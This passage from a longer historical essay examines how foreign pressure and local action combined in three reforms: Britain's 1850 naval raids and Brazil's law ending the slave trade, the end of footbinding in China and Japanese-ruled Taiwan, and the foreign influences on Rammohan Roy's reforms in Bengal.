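Average slave imports in the four years after the Aberdeen Act were almost three times those of the four years up to its passage. The figures are estimates, because smugglers did not report their cargoes, and The Times warned that only the proportions between the years were likely to be right. The newspaper blamed British trade policy. In 1846 Parliament had opened the British market to slave-grown Brazilian sugar, so Britain was raising the demand for slaves while its navy hunted the ships that carried them. Graden adds that planters and traders hurried to bring in as many Africans as they could because they expected the navy to stop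 the trade eventually.

### The raids of 1850

By the end of the 1840s many people in Britain wanted to stop using the navy against the slave trade. Even the Anti-Slavery Society had argued for withdrawing the squadron that patrolled the African coast. The prime minister, Lord John Russell, kept it there only by threatening to resign if the House of Commons voted against him. Lord Howden, the British minister in Rio de Janeiro, saw little hope of progress under any Brazilian government, writing that "all parties are alike in their hatred of us."

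Lord Palmerston, back at the Foreign Office, chose more force instead. In 1850 he strengthened the South Atlantic squadron and ordered it to seize slave ships inside Brazilian waters and ports, an open violation of Brazil's sovereignty. Warships and coastal forts exchanged fire, most seriously at Paranaguá in southern Brazil that July.

Paulino Soares de Sousa, Brazil's foreign minister, argued that the country could no longer resist "the ideas of the age in which we live". He also worried that continued clashes would disrupt the coastal trade on which Brazil depended and might lead to a blockade or war with Britain, just as Brazil was preparing to fight the Argentine ruler Juan Manuel de Rosas over Uruguay. On 4 September Brazil enacted a new law against the slave trade, named after the justice minister, Eusébio de Queirós. This time provincial presidents, police chiefs and magistrates enforced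 it. The last known attempt to land slaves took place in 1855.

The yearly figures suggest that the trade had slowed before the law passed. If ships had kept landing people at the 1849 rate, they would have brought in about 36,500 by 4 September, but the estimate for the whole of 1850 is only 23,000. The estimates are rough, and landings may have varied by season, but a fall that large suggests a cause earlier than the September law. The British seizures are an obvious candidate, and so is the temporary glut of slaves that Bethell mentions, after four years of enormous imports.

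### Bethell, Needell and the Brazilian state

Bethell is the best-known advocate of the view that British force ended the Brazilian slave trade. In *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)*, he calls the decision to send the navy into Brazilian waters "largely responsible" for both the new law and its enforcement. He finds that individual Brazilians had denounced slavery since the 1820s, but he finds no organised movement or popular campaign against the slave trade like the one in Britain. No Brazilian played as large a role as Roy or Vidyasagar did in India.

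In *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, Jeffrey Needell (2001) agrees with Bethell that British pressure was centrally important, though he is sometimes presented as Bethell's opponent. He thinks Bethell gave too little attention to Brazilian politics, to how the state dealt with the planters, and to the men in charge. According to Graden's summary, historians like Needell hold that the cabinet decided in January 1850 to end slave imports. Its members had put down a series of provincial revolts, built a strong central government and won the confidence of planters and merchants, so they could ask both groups to give up the trade.

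If the cabinet decided in January, the fighting at Paranaguá in July did not cause the decision. But British seizures under the Aberdeen Act had by then continued for more than four years, so the ministers were still deciding under foreign pressure. They did not enact the law until September. Their party had long protected the slave trade, and Paulino had good reason to present the ban as his government's own policy rather than a surrender to British force.

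Bethell concedes much of Needell's argument. He writes that in 1850, probably for the first time since independence, Britain was pressing a Brazilian government that had the legitimacy and resources to defy slave owners. The weak governments of the 1830s had also faced British pressure, but their law against the slave trade went unenforced.

The two decades before the ban give some support to the view that ending the trade took both British force and Brazilian enforcement. From 1845 to 1849 the British navy acted without Brazilian help, and imports soared. The conservative cabinet that ended the trade took office in September 1848, with most of the authority it would have in 1850, yet traders landed 54,000 people in its first full year. Neither the patrols at sea nor a capable Brazilian government stopped the trade alone. It collapsed once the navy entered the harbours and the government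 enforced its own law. This is only one sequence of events, and the glut complicates it, but it fits Needell's version of the argument better than one in which the navy ended the trade by itself.

The Times gave Brazil nearly all the credit. It argued that Britain's "unreasoning violence" had probably delayed the Brazilian decision, and that a smuggling trade ends only when people resolve not to smuggle. The newspaper had opposed the African squadron, so it had its own record to defend. Its evidence that imports rose and fell regardless of the squadron is fair, but most of its table covers years when the navy was chasing ships at sea. The table is little help in judging the raids on Brazilian ports, which began only in 1850.

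### Fear of the enslaved

Graden thinks this dispute between diplomats and statesmen overlooks the enslaved. In January 1835 about 600 African slaves and freedmen, many of them Muslims, fought soldiers and police in the streets of Salvador for three hours, and at least seventy rebels died. The provincial assembly of Bahia soon asked the national parliament to stop the slave trade, and officials were still citing the revolt fifteen years later. In 1848 police in the far south uncovered a plot that supposedly involved 1,500 slaves, and investigators near Rio reported a secret society planning to poison slave owners. The next year about 300 slaves rose in Espírito Santo and demanded their freedom.

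Needell responded, in a passage Graden quotes, by asking how terrified slaveholders could have been if they bought Africans "with such eagerness". This is a strong objection, because Brazil's largest imports came more than a decade after the Salvador revolt, and some went to Salvador itself. Graden replies that planters put immediate profit ahead of a future danger, and that traders bribed the officials who might have stopped them. This explains how fear and heavy buying could exist together, but it also means that fear alone did not stop the trade.

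Graden's best witness is Eusébio de Queirós, who told parliament in 1852 that signs of revolt in several districts had produced a "salutary" terror. Planters who had defended the trade, he said, were now the first to want it ended. But he was speaking two years after the ban, and like Paulino he had a motive to give a Brazilian explanation for a law that many Brazilians considered a national humiliation. Some of the other events Graden cites, such as the arrests of African Muslims in Recife in 1853, happened after the ban and so cannot have caused it.

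The slaves' resistance and the navy's raids also affected each other. Africans in the ports watched British crews defy the most powerful merchants in the country, and some helped the crews as interpreters and informants. In August 1848 the British diplomat James Hudson attributed a change he saw in official opinion to the seizures under the Aberdeen Act, terror at the number of recently arrived Africans, and Brazil's isolation abroad. He was inclined to flatter British policy, but he was writing two years before the law passed and had no need to account for it.

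*British Empire and the Suppression of the Slave Trade to Brazil* looks beyond both governments and places the end of the trade within a series of upheavals in world commodity markets. This approach works particularly well for the great rise in slave imports after 1846, which neither diplomacy nor Brazilian politics explains. But the sugar market stayed open in 1850 and 1851, when slave imports collapsed.

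### Who stayed enslaved

The law of 1850 stopped the slave ships but freed few of the people they had already brought. Britain maintained that every African landed since 1830 was legally free, along with their children and grandchildren. Sérgio Teixeira de Macedo, Brazil's minister in London, replied that freeing them would destroy the empire, and that "in slavery they must remain". They remained enslaved, and a national register of slaves in 1872 settled the question of their status in their owners' favour. In 1864 Britain did get freedom papers for some 5,000 Africans whom the courts or the Brazilian authorities had nominally liberated years before.

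Planters also replaced some of the imported slaves with slaves from within Brazil. For twenty years traders moved 5,000 or 6,000 people a year from the north and other declining regions to the coffee provinces, about a tenth of the number the Atlantic trade had supplied at its height. Deaths among Brazil's slaves outnumbered births, so the slave population began to shrink, but slavery lasted until 1888.

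Palmerston thought Brazil would go back to importing Africans if Britain relaxed its pressure. In 1858 he defended keeping the Aberdeen Act in reserve so that Brazil would hold to "the policy which you compelled them to adopt". Britain did not repeal the act until 1869, so nobody can tell whether Brazilian governments of the 1850s would have enforced the ban without that threat.

Emperor Pedro II evidently remembered Brazil's abolition of the slave trade in 1850 as forced. In January 1864, with the American Civil War going against slavery, he told his new prime minister to think about the future of slavery in Brazil. In the instructions, which Bethell quotes, he said he wanted to avoid a repeat of what the country had gone through over the slave trade. He suggested freeing the children of slave mothers, which Brazil did in 1871. Parliament passed that law without being forced to by a British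 fleet, though the emperor had begun work on it partly to prevent such an intervention.

### What the comparison can prove

| Reform | Who began it | Who could punish | What changed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaipur's ban on sati, 1846 | The British agent, using a Hindu argument and local allies | Jaipur's own government, under British supervision | Other Rajput states passed bans; burnings became rare but continued in some ruling families |
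| Hindu Widows' Remarriage Act, 1856 | Vidyasagar and other Hindu reformers | Nobody, if a family refused to let a widow remarry | About sixty weddings arranged by Vidyasagar in a decade; some widows lost property |
| End of the slave trade to Brazil, 1850 | Britain, by treaty, from 1826 | The British navy at sea and in ports; Brazilian police and courts on land | Imports fell from 54,000 in 1849 to about 3,300 in 1851; slavery continued until 1888 |

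The reforms that succeeded differed from those that failed in what they required, as well as in whether anyone could punish offenders. To stop sati or the slave trade, a government had to prevent a conspicuous act by a few people. Few families burned widows, and a slave ship needed a crew, a landing place and buyers. Remarriage required thousands of families to do something their neighbours despised, and the police could not make a man marry a widow. Vidyasagar's Act might have achieved just as little if an elected Indian parliament had passed it.

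Brazil shows that a law made under foreign pressure can go unenforced for almost twenty years, and Jaipur shows that Britain could get a ban without passing one itself. But British power backed all three reforms, so none of them shows what local people would have done without it. Jaipur's council might have banned sati a generation later, or Brazil's ministers might have stopped the slave ships once they feared the next revolt. To test whether foreign force was necessary, we would need a place where reformers faced a similar custom and no foreign government could overrule its defenders.

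## Who supplied the ideas and the method? The end of footbinding in China

Foreign powers defeated China in several wars after 1839 and took ports, indemnities and legal privileges, but none demanded that Chinese families stop binding their daughters' feet. Chinese governments passed the laws against footbinding on the mainland, and in many places the custom collapsed within a generation. Foreigners still had a part in this. Chinese writers had condemned footbinding for centuries with little effect, and the first organised way for families to give it up together came from a missionary's congregation in the 1870s.

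### The custom

A mother usually began binding when her daughter was between five and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the sole, forced the sole towards the heel, and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night for years, until it was about four inches long. Milder styles only folded the toes under to narrow the foot. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) lists ulcers, gangrene and paralysis among the complications, and repeats an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died, though nobody counted the deaths. The damage often lasted for life. In a 1997 study of 193 elderly women in Beijing, described by the Museum of the City of San Francisco, 38 percent of those aged 80 or over had deformities from binding.

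Footbinding probably began among palace dancers in the tenth or eleventh century and spread from the court to the upper classes and then to ordinary households. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates estimate that nearly 200 million women had bound feet in the nineteenth century alone, but they warn that any such figure involves a lot of guesswork.

Their book opens with the memory of an 80-year-old woman from Shaanxi, in the north-west, whom they call Lovely Flower. When she was seven, in about 1935, her mother took her to the buckwheat fields, bound her feet and hit her when she cried. Her mother said that the girl's feet were too big and no family would want her as a daughter-in-law. She then made her walk home and sit spinning thread, some of it for neighbours who paid in money or steamed bread. The story includes both of the main explanations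 for footbinding, marriage and work.

### Chinese critics and Manchu bans

Some of the earliest known critics were Confucian scholars. *Foot-binding and Ruism* (2022) quotes Xu Ji, who in the eleventh century praised a hard-working, mud-covered woman who had no time to bind her feet. In the thirteenth century, Che Ruoshui objected to the custom out of pity for small girls and wrote that he did not know when it had started.

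In 1828 the novelist Li Ruzhen published *Flowers in the Mirror*, in which a merchant, Lin Zhiyang, reaches a country ruled by women. Its female king chooses him for her harem. Attendants pierce his ears and bind his feet, beating him when he tears off the bandages, until his flesh rots and he can hardly stand. Li's argument, that no man would put up with what men expected of women, came almost fifty years before the first missionary society against footbinding.

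China's rulers had objected too. The Manchus, who conquered the country from the north-east in 1644, did not bind their own daughters' feet. Mackie dates their attempt to abolish the custom among the Chinese to 1665. The edict failed despite frightening penalties, and they soon withdrew it. Another failed in 1847.

The Manchus were able to change some Chinese customs by force. In 1645 they ordered Chinese men to shave the front of the head and wear a pigtail, on pain of death, and after much bloodshed most men obeyed. This order was easier to enforce than a ban on footbinding, because any official could see a man's forehead in the street, while a girl's feet were under bandages in her parents' house. Obeying it also didn't stop a man from marrying, whereas unbound feet could make it hard for a girl to find a husband. It is debatable whether the Manchus count as an outside power, as it is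 for the Mughals in India, but even with garrisons across the country they could not end footbinding by decree.

### The pledge at Xiamen

The first Protestant missionaries to act against footbinding found that to get a girl to unbind her feet, they also had to find her a husband. Alicia Little, a British writer who lived in China, collected examples in *Anti-Footbinding* (1899). A mission school that opened at Hangzhou in 1867 fed and clothed its girls for about ten years on condition that they unbound their feet. It grew from three pupils to fifty, and almost all of those who left married Christian men. Mr McKee, a missionary at Datong in the north, had no bridegrooms for his six schoolgirls because no boy in the town would get engaged to a girl with large feet. Another missionary, at Kalgan, paid towards the betrothal money of a young man who would have preferred a wife with small feet.

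Other missions, including the Roman Catholics and the American Episcopal Church, had at first thought it wiser to conform to the custom.

In 1874 or 1875 (accounts differ), John Macgowan of the London Missionary Society called a meeting of Chinese Christian women in the south-eastern port of Xiamen. Nine of them agreed to join a society against footbinding. Its members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Mackie traces this use of pledges to the American temperance movement, whose members pledged in public to give up alcohol.

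The promise about sons made the promise about daughters practical, because a mother who left her daughter's feet unbound could name families that had already agreed to accept such a girl as a daughter-in-law. The idea of the pledge was foreign, but Chinese women signed it and put their own children's marriages at risk.

### From Shanghai to the imperial court

Little founded the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai in April 1895 to reach wealthy families who were not Christian. None of her committee could read Chinese. They first reprinted a poem against footbinding by a Chinese woman from Hangzhou, then worried about which kind of Chinese to use for their first tract. Women might have understood the local dialect if they had been able to read, but scholars would have despised it. The committee chose the classical language, which meant addressing the tract to men.

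At a society meeting in Chongqing, far up the Yangzi, a missionary used a rubber pipe to show how binding cuts off the blood. The Chinese guests agreed that footbinding was useless but thought that people could only give it up "little by little". Women from Nanjing and Hubei named places at home where nobody bound feet, and Cantonese guests nodded when a speaker mentioned their people. Mackie thinks learning about foreign women's feet helped the Chinese see that another way of living was possible, but these women already knew of examples in China.

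Kang Youwei, a Confucian scholar from Guangdong and the best-known Chinese opponent of footbinding, refused to bind his own daughters' feet. *Foot Binding* dates his first society to 1883, while *Kang Youwei and the Daughters of Socialism*, a partisan blog essay, dates his Guangdong society to 1895 and its expansion to Shanghai to 1897. According to Mackie, the Shanghai society eventually had 300,000 members. He thinks reformers outside the churches copied the pledge from the missionaries, which is plausible because Kang read missionary periodicals. China had about 450 million people, so the society had roughly one member for every 1,500. A following that small could matter only if its members lived close enough together to arrange marriages.

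In 1898 Kang asked the young Guangxu emperor to forbid footbinding. He argued that nothing made foreigners ridicule China more, and that women with bound feet bore weak sons, who made weak soldiers. That September the emperor's aunt, the Empress Dowager Cixi, seized power and ended his reforms, and Kang fled to Japan. In 1902 she issued her own edict against footbinding, in which she asked the educated classes to persuade families to stop but set no punishment. The new republic banned the custom in 1912, and Mackie reports that this time people in many places obeyed.

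### Why no family could stop alone

Mackie's explanation of the sudden end starts with Chinese parents whom the missionary Justus Doolittle had met in the 1860s. They thought footbinding useless but did it anyway for the sake of a proper marriage. Mackie compares them to drivers in Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Even if every Swede had preferred the right, no driver could have switched alone without crashing. A convention of this kind can survive even when everyone dislikes it, because each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

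The table below applies the same logic to footbinding, using invented numbers for 100 families who marry only among themselves. Each score combines a daughter's marriage prospects with the condition of her feet, and a family that binds when everyone else does scores 0.

| Other families that have stopped | Score for natural feet | Score for bound feet | Natural feet, after a campaign | Bound feet, after a campaign |
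|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0 | −20 | −8 |
| 30 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 22 |
| 99 | 69 | 49.5 | 79 | 41.5 |

If only one family stops binding, it scores −30, because nobody will marry its daughter. Each further family that stops adds one point to the score for natural feet, because one more household will accept her. It also adds half a point to the score for bound feet, because they become rarer and so a greater advantage with the families that still want them.

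In Mackie's model, if 31 families pledge together to stop footbinding, each has 30 others to marry into and scores 0, the same as when every family bound. The first of the model's two thresholds is therefore 32 families, the smallest group in which every member gains by stopping together.

The second threshold is the tipping point, where natural feet become the better choice for families that have made no pledge. In the first two columns of scores, this happens once more than 60 other families have stopped. Until then, a member of the association could do better by secretly binding, because with 30 others keeping their word, bound feet score 15 and natural feet 0. On Mackie's own assumptions this temptation should last until the second threshold, although he writes that it ends at the first. The pledges therefore had to be public. A family that broke its word in front of its congregation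 or neighbours lost honour, and that loss could outweigh the benefit of a better match.

Campaigners could also lower the tipping point. In the last two columns, lectures on health and foreign opinion have made people value natural feet 10 points more and bound feet 8 points less. The two choices now score the same when 24 other families have stopped binding. The 31 families who pledged earlier exceed that number, so everyone else follows. The lectures alone would have changed nobody's behaviour, because a family that stopped alone would still score −20, compared with −8 if it continued.

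Centuries of Chinese criticism achieved so little because critics such as Xu Ji, Che Ruoshui and Li Ruzhen gave parents reasons to dislike footbinding, but no assurance that anyone would marry daughters with unbound feet. The Manchu bans might have given that assurance if parents had believed their neighbours would obey.

### The girls of Ding County

Mackie's model predicts that when a convention of this kind ends, it ends fast. His main evidence comes from Ding County, a conservative farming area about 125 miles south of Beijing, where the American sociologist Sidney Gamble compared women of different ages. Mackie says the share of the population with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. Those years make more sense as birth years, since women with bound feet were still alive in 1919. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah reads them that way in a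 passage quoted in Big Think's *How to Change Society*, where he says that 99 percent of the women born before 1890 had bound feet and none of those born after 1919 did.

Girls born in 1899 reached the usual age for binding in about 1906, four years after Cixi's edict and eleven years after Little founded her society. If 94 percent of them still had their feet bound, neither had made much difference in Ding County. Girls born just after 1919 reached that age in about 1926. The custom therefore collapsed over roughly twenty years, which is very fast for one that had lasted centuries, but slower than a single marriage market would tip in the model.

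Mackie's answer is that the county contained many local marriage markets that overlapped at the edges, so one could tip and then help to tip the next. But this also makes the model harder to refute, because a chain of sudden changes in separate villages looks like a gradual decline in county-wide figures.

### Shame before foreigners

Appiah gives most of the credit to national honour. In *The Honor Code* (2010) he compares the ends of footbinding, duelling and the Atlantic slave trade, and denies that people in any of these cases were "bowled over by new moral arguments" (quoted in Anisfield-Wolf Book Awards, *Kwame Anthony Appiah Speaks on National Honor at Severance Hall Lecture*, 2013). Everyone had always known that binding hurt. In his account, educated Chinese turned against it when they began to compare their country with others and felt ashamed.

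The obvious evidence is Kang's memorial, which complained of foreign ridicule, and a fiction contest on the evils of Chinese society that John Fryer, an English translator in Shanghai, held in 1895. According to *Bound Feet Travel* (Huang, 2020), the competitors pictured footbinding as a foreigner watching them might see it. The London Review of Books' *Cinderella's Sisters*, a review of Dorothy Ko's history of footbinding, describes how reformers attacked the customs that missionaries had criticised most. The reformers also lumped several ways of binding together as "bound feet", the opposite of "heavenly" or natural feet.

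The timing also fits, since Japan defeated China in 1895 and the Shanghai societies date from that year and 1897. Chinese critics had made the moral case against footbinding long before, so the comparison with other countries was the new element, and foreigners supplied much of it.

A critic in International Socialism objects that Appiah names none of the Chinese women who campaigned, and that Cixi's edict was the act of an "embattled, laggard autocracy" trying to stay in power. The first objection is fair. Qiu Jin, for instance, unbound her own feet and argued publicly for women's education before the Qing government executed her in 1907. The second is a weaker objection to Appiah's argument, since Cixi's regime was in danger partly because so many educated Chinese thought it had humiliated the country.

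Appiah's main difficulty is explaining the change in the villages. Shame before foreigners might have moved a scholar who read the Shanghai newspapers, but it is hard to see how it reached a rural mother. Mackie reports in a footnote that when Gates asked rural women about their childhoods, almost none remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding. This also counts against Mackie's own account, but he replies that Gates's work contains signs that the societies and the example of the elite influenced villagers indirectly.

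Appiah's and Mackie's accounts are closer than they first appear. In a magazine article quoted in *How does repugnance change over time?* (2010), Appiah says a "second essential reason" for the campaign's success was that it created organisations whose members made pledges. On this combined view, foreign ridicule motivated the reformers, and the pledge gave them a way to act.

### Thread, cloth and girls' hands

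Bossen and Gates disagree with both men and explain the end of footbinding by changes in girls' work. Most Chinese women lived in villages, where poor households needed their daughters to work. Girls began spinning, weaving and making other handcrafts at about seven, for the family's use and for sale, and binding their feet kept them from running off to play. Then factories began to sell thread and cloth more cheaply than girls could make them. Once a daughter's handwork earned nothing, her mother had one less reason to bind her feet.

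Between 1991 and 2010, Bossen, Gates and their colleagues asked elderly women what work they had done before marriage and whether their feet had been bound. Jiao, reviewing *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, counts 1,943 interviews in 16 counties across eight provinces, plus an earlier survey of about 5,000 women. CNN (2017) puts the interviews at just under 1,800. In the combined village data, girls who had done handwork for income were significantly more likely to have had bound feet than girls who had not. Footbinding declined earlier in places where girls were not doing such work.

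They apply the same explanation to Ding County, which is famous among historians for its experiments in mass education. The largest of these began in 1926, when the first girls born after 1919 were reaching the age for binding, so education on that scale came too late to explain most of the fall. The railway from Beijing had reached the county by 1906, about when the decline began, and made it easier to bring in factory goods.

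Jiao accepts that industry helped to end footbinding but doubts that the need for girls' labour explains why mothers bound their daughters' feet. Some girls had their feet bound at four, before they could do much handwork, and others not until fifteen. Mothers may have sincerely believed that binding was necessary for marriage, and the spinning may have been a by-product. Jiao's most serious objection is that the study did not include marriage as a variable, so it cannot show which motive counted for more.

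Another difficulty is that handwork and footbinding were disappearing over the same decades. Women born earlier were more likely to have spun for money and to have had bound feet, and this alone could make the two look connected. The most convincing comparison would be between girls of the same age in the same village who did different work.

If Bossen and Gates are right, outsiders contributed to the end of footbinding in a way no reformer had planned. Some of the cheap thread and cloth came from foreign mills, and the merchants who sold it were not trying to end footbinding. Chinese-owned mills soon had the same effect.

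Marriage and labour could both have mattered. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, model footbinding as a way for women to compete for husbands once men had more opportunity to rise in society. In their archival data, footbinding was correlated positively with men's social mobility and negatively with the value of the female labour lost to it. In 1905 China abolished the imperial examinations, which had been men's main route upwards for centuries. The abolition fits the timing of the decline in Ding County about as well as the railway does.

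### Taiwan under Japanese rule

Taiwan gives a better test because its rulers counted the women with bound feet. Japan took the island from China in 1895 and considered footbinding a corrupt custom, but feared a backlash against an outright ban. Cheng, Fan and Wu (2021), in *Sweet Unbinding*, describe how the colonial government instead ran newspaper campaigns, sent speakers to schools and sponsored natural-foot societies run by local doctors, businessmen and scholars. It outlawed binding young girls' feet in 1915.

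The Hoklo, descendants of settlers from Fujian, made up about four-fifths of the islanders and practiced footbinding. Another 13 percent were Hakka, who almost never did. The share of Hoklo women with bound feet fell from 68 percent in 1905 to 11 percent in 1920.

The 1905 census suggests that the early campaigns influenced parents. Between 75 and 80 percent of women over 25 had bound feet, and nearly all of them had passed the age for binding before the Japanese arrived. Among girls aged 11 to 15, the figure was 54.6 percent. The drop came ten years before the ban and before the sugar industry transformed farming. But the campaigns had persuaded almost no grown women to take off their bandages, and fewer than 1 percent of those who had ever had bound feet had unbound them.

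Ten years later, 63 percent had unbound their feet. Unbinding was painful and only partly restored a woman's strength, so Cheng and colleagues looked for what had made it worthwhile. Sugarcane was spreading quickly, and growing it took about five times as much female labour as growing rice on the same land. They compared townships and used the narrow railways that sugar companies had built only to carry cane to separate the crop's effect from that of other kinds of development. Where the share of land under cane was one standard deviation higher, the share of women who had unbound their feet was 18.9 percentage points higher.

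The ban came in April 1915, six months before the October census, and some of the 63 percent may have unbound in that time because the police were encouraging them to. The ban covered the whole island, so it cannot by itself explain why cane townships changed more than others, but it may make the sugar boom look more important to the overall change than it was.

Cheng and colleagues also found support for the marriage explanation. Hakka men did not look for wives with bound feet, and they often married Hoklo women. In villages and districts with more Hakka, fewer Hoklo women had bound feet, and the rate dropped sharply once the Hakka made up about 6 percent of the population. Mackie's model would predict this pattern, though Hoklo families might also have been copying their neighbours or doing similar farm work. The researchers' further checks suggest that copying was not the main cause.

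Taiwan fits Bossen and Gates's argument poorly. The island had little cotton industry and bought most of its cloth, yet at least three in four older Hoklo women had bound feet. Hoklo girls did other kinds of handwork, but the loss of spinning and weaving can hardly have ended the custom there. The cane results support a broader version of the economic argument, in which families gave up footbinding when they needed women to walk and work outdoors.

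The Japanese ban in Taiwan probably sped up the end of footbinding, but it does not show that foreign law was necessary. Parents had begun to stop long before the ban, and the mainland gave up the custom without a colonial government. The Japanese did give money and official backing to the local societies that campaigned against footbinding, which makes those societies less independent than Kang's.

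### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Evidence from Ding County cannot show which explanation is right, because the railway, the end of the examinations, the revolution of 1911 and the republic's ban all came during or just before the twenty years in which footbinding collapsed. Dates for individual villages would be more useful. If Mackie is right, families who married into one another's villages should have stopped at nearly the same time, even when their daughters did different work. If Bossen and Gates are right, neighbouring villages should have stopped at different times when one lost its market for handmade thread before the other. On Appiah's account, the change should have spread from newspaper readers and pupils of the new schools, whatever the price of thread.

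Marriage records could test whether bound feet helped a girl find a husband, but the evidence so far is mixed. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in Sichuan in which 34 percent of women who had had bound feet married into richer families, compared with 30 percent of the others. In Taiwan, Hoklo women with bound feet married at 18.6 on average, and those without at 20.4. These are modest advantages for such a painful operation. But in Mackie's model, parents kept binding because of what they expected to happen to an unbound daughter, and they could be badly wrong about that as long as no family left a daughter's feet unbound.

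Footbinding's permanent end favours Mackie's account. Demand for women's handwork rose and fell with wars and prices, and other restrictions on women returned in some places after they had weakened, but footbinding did not come back. If it had ended for purely economic reasons, we would expect at least some revivals. If it was a convention, as Mackie argues, it should stay abandoned once enough families have given it up, because a family that went back to binding on its own would gain nothing.

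None of this evidence would show that the pledge had to come from abroad. In the 1990s villagers at Malicounda, in Senegal, publicly promised to give up female genital cutting, and their neighbours then made their own pledges. Mackie had recommended exactly this in a 1996 article, but he later learned that the villagers had come up with the idea without having heard of him or the article. However, they had been attending classes on health and human rights run by Tostan, an organisation founded by an American.

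## Foreign ideas in reforms counted as homegrown

Like the pledge at Malicounda, many reforms that historians call homegrown owed something to foreigners. Local people led Rammohan Roy's campaign in Bengal, the Indian movement against caste and the British campaign against slavery, but they all used foreign books, teachers or witnesses. If they could not have succeeded without this help, crediting the reforms to local leaders explains less than it seems to.

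A reformer can borrow an argument, an example or prestige from abroad. With a good argument against a practice, a reformer can persuade people who don't know who first made the argument. A society that has already given up the practice can serve as an example, because it shows that people can live without it. A reformer borrows prestige by using the respect or fear that an audience already feels for foreigners, as Kang Youwei did when he told the Chinese emperor how foreigners ridiculed bound feet.

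### Roy's Persian education

The first foreign learning Roy mastered was Islamic, though his opponents blamed his opinions on the Europeans he spent time with. *Rammohun Roy* (Ball, 1933) says his Brahman family had served the Muslim rulers of Bengal for generations, although his mother's relatives were still priests. Persian was the language of the courts, and any Bengali who wanted a government post had to learn it.

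Around 1804 Roy published his first known work, *Tuhfat-ul-Muwahhidin* ("A Gift to Monotheists"), in Persian with an Arabic introduction. He argued that people everywhere believe in one creator but differ over rites and miracles because they trust what their ancestors and priests have told them. He divided mankind into deceivers, the deceived, those who are both and those who are neither. Much of his vocabulary came from Islamic logic and theology. According to *Cosmotopia Delineated* (2020), a study of his work with Christians in Calcutta, he became fluent in English only after settling there in 1815. His distrust of priests and belief in one God therefore probably owed little to English books, although he already worked for Company officials and may have picked up some European ideas from them.

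It is debatable whether this learning was foreign. Muslims had governed Bengal for about six centuries, so Persian was hardly more foreign to an official's son there than Latin was to a clergyman's son in England. Ball also records a purely Hindu explanation from Mahendranath Vidyanidhi, a scholar from Roy's family, who traced Roy's monotheism to the household's refusal to worship any god but Vishnu. But many families with the same rule went on worshipping images, so the rule cannot explain much by itself.

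In Calcutta, Roy cited as his authority the Upanishads, the philosophical texts that close the Vedas. He translated several of them into Bengali and English and argued that they taught the worship of one God without images. By 1815 he also knew of the Unitarians, Protestants who reject the Trinity and were prominent in British and American reform movements. The Anglican bishop of Calcutta claimed to have talked him out of naming his first discussion group a "Unitarian Society", and in 1819 Roy called his followers "the Brahmyu or Unitarian Hindoo community". By then he had believed in one God for at least fifteen years, though the label was new.

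Roy published his first tract against sati in 1818. He founded a committee with Unitarians in 1821 and began writing to Unitarians in Britain in 1822, so he cannot have taken his case from either group.

### The missionary whom Roy converted

Baptist missionaries had hoped to convert Roy, but they fell out with him in 1820, when he published *The Precepts of Jesus*, a selection from the Gospels that kept the moral teaching and left out the miracles. Joshua Marshman, a missionary at Serampore, denounced it as the work of a "heathen". Roy was also correcting a Bengali translation of the Gospels with two younger Baptists. One of them, William Adam, came to share Roy's doubts about the Trinity and declared himself a Unitarian. Another Baptist described this as "The heathen Ram Mohunroy converting a Missionary!", and Adam's chapel expelled him in September 1821.

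Roy and Adam founded the Calcutta Unitarian Committee that same month, with the stated aim of spreading Unitarian Christianity in British India. Its core members were three Britons and two Bengalis, Roy and the businessman Dwarkanath Tagore. Adam hoped that Hindus who believed in one God would eventually become Christians, but Roy saw no need for that. When a Harvard professor asked whether Indians ought to convert, Roy answered that God accepted anyone who feared him and acted rightly, whatever their form of worship.

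Roy supported the committee more than he learned from it. He helped pay for Adam's ministry and started a free school for sixty to eighty boys. He also founded and funded a press, which printed a Unitarian sermon from America as well as his own tracts on Hindu reform and women's ancient legal rights. Unitarians in London and Boston contributed to Adam's salary from 1827, but his congregation dwindled and he gave up the post in June 1828.

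Within days Roy formed a new society, later called the Brahmo Samaj, for Hindus who worshipped one God. It took the Vedas as its authority and did not use the Bible. Adam complained to an American supporter that its object was "strictly Hindu and not Christian". Roy may have learned something from Adam about running a congregation and keeping in touch with sympathisers abroad, but he did not adopt the Christian doctrine that Adam had hoped to spread.

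Ideas also travelled from Calcutta to Britain and America. Unitarians had no history of foreign missions. *Cosmotopia Delineated* credits Adam's discussions with Roy for the approach they adopted, which put moral teaching and work with educated Hindus ahead of conversion. In *Rammohun Roy and the Making of Victorian Britain* (2010), the historian Lynn Zastoupil examines Roy's fame among British campaigners for a free press, free trade, women's rights and constitutional reform, including the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In Zastoupil's reading, Roy reversed the usual comparison by portraying England as behind in the progress towards rational religion. Zastoupil points out in a chapter on the Unitarians that they had great economic power and political influence in Liverpool, Bristol and Manchester, so Roy's British friends were well placed to make him known.

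Roy's fame is a loose measure of his influence, because most of the people who praised him for defending a free press already wanted one. He was a useful example to them of a Hindu who had reasoned his way to opinions like theirs. His effect on Mary Carpenter is easier to see. She met him in Bristol in 1833, and Harris Manchester College, an Oxford college with Unitarian roots, describes his visit as a profound influence on her. She later campaigned for girls' education in India. William Adam went on to help found a community of abolitionists in the United States.

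Harris Manchester College also mentions a view that Roy's welcome in Britain gave his reforms credibility and so increased the influence of the Brahmo Samaj in India. Any prestige he gained there cannot have helped bring about the ban on sati, because he did not reach Britain until 1831, after the ban.

### Phule and the word "slavery"

In the 1820s Roy wrote to an American Unitarian praising the United States as a free nation, without mentioning its slaves. Fifty years later Jotirao Phule dedicated a book on caste to the Americans who had freed the slaves.

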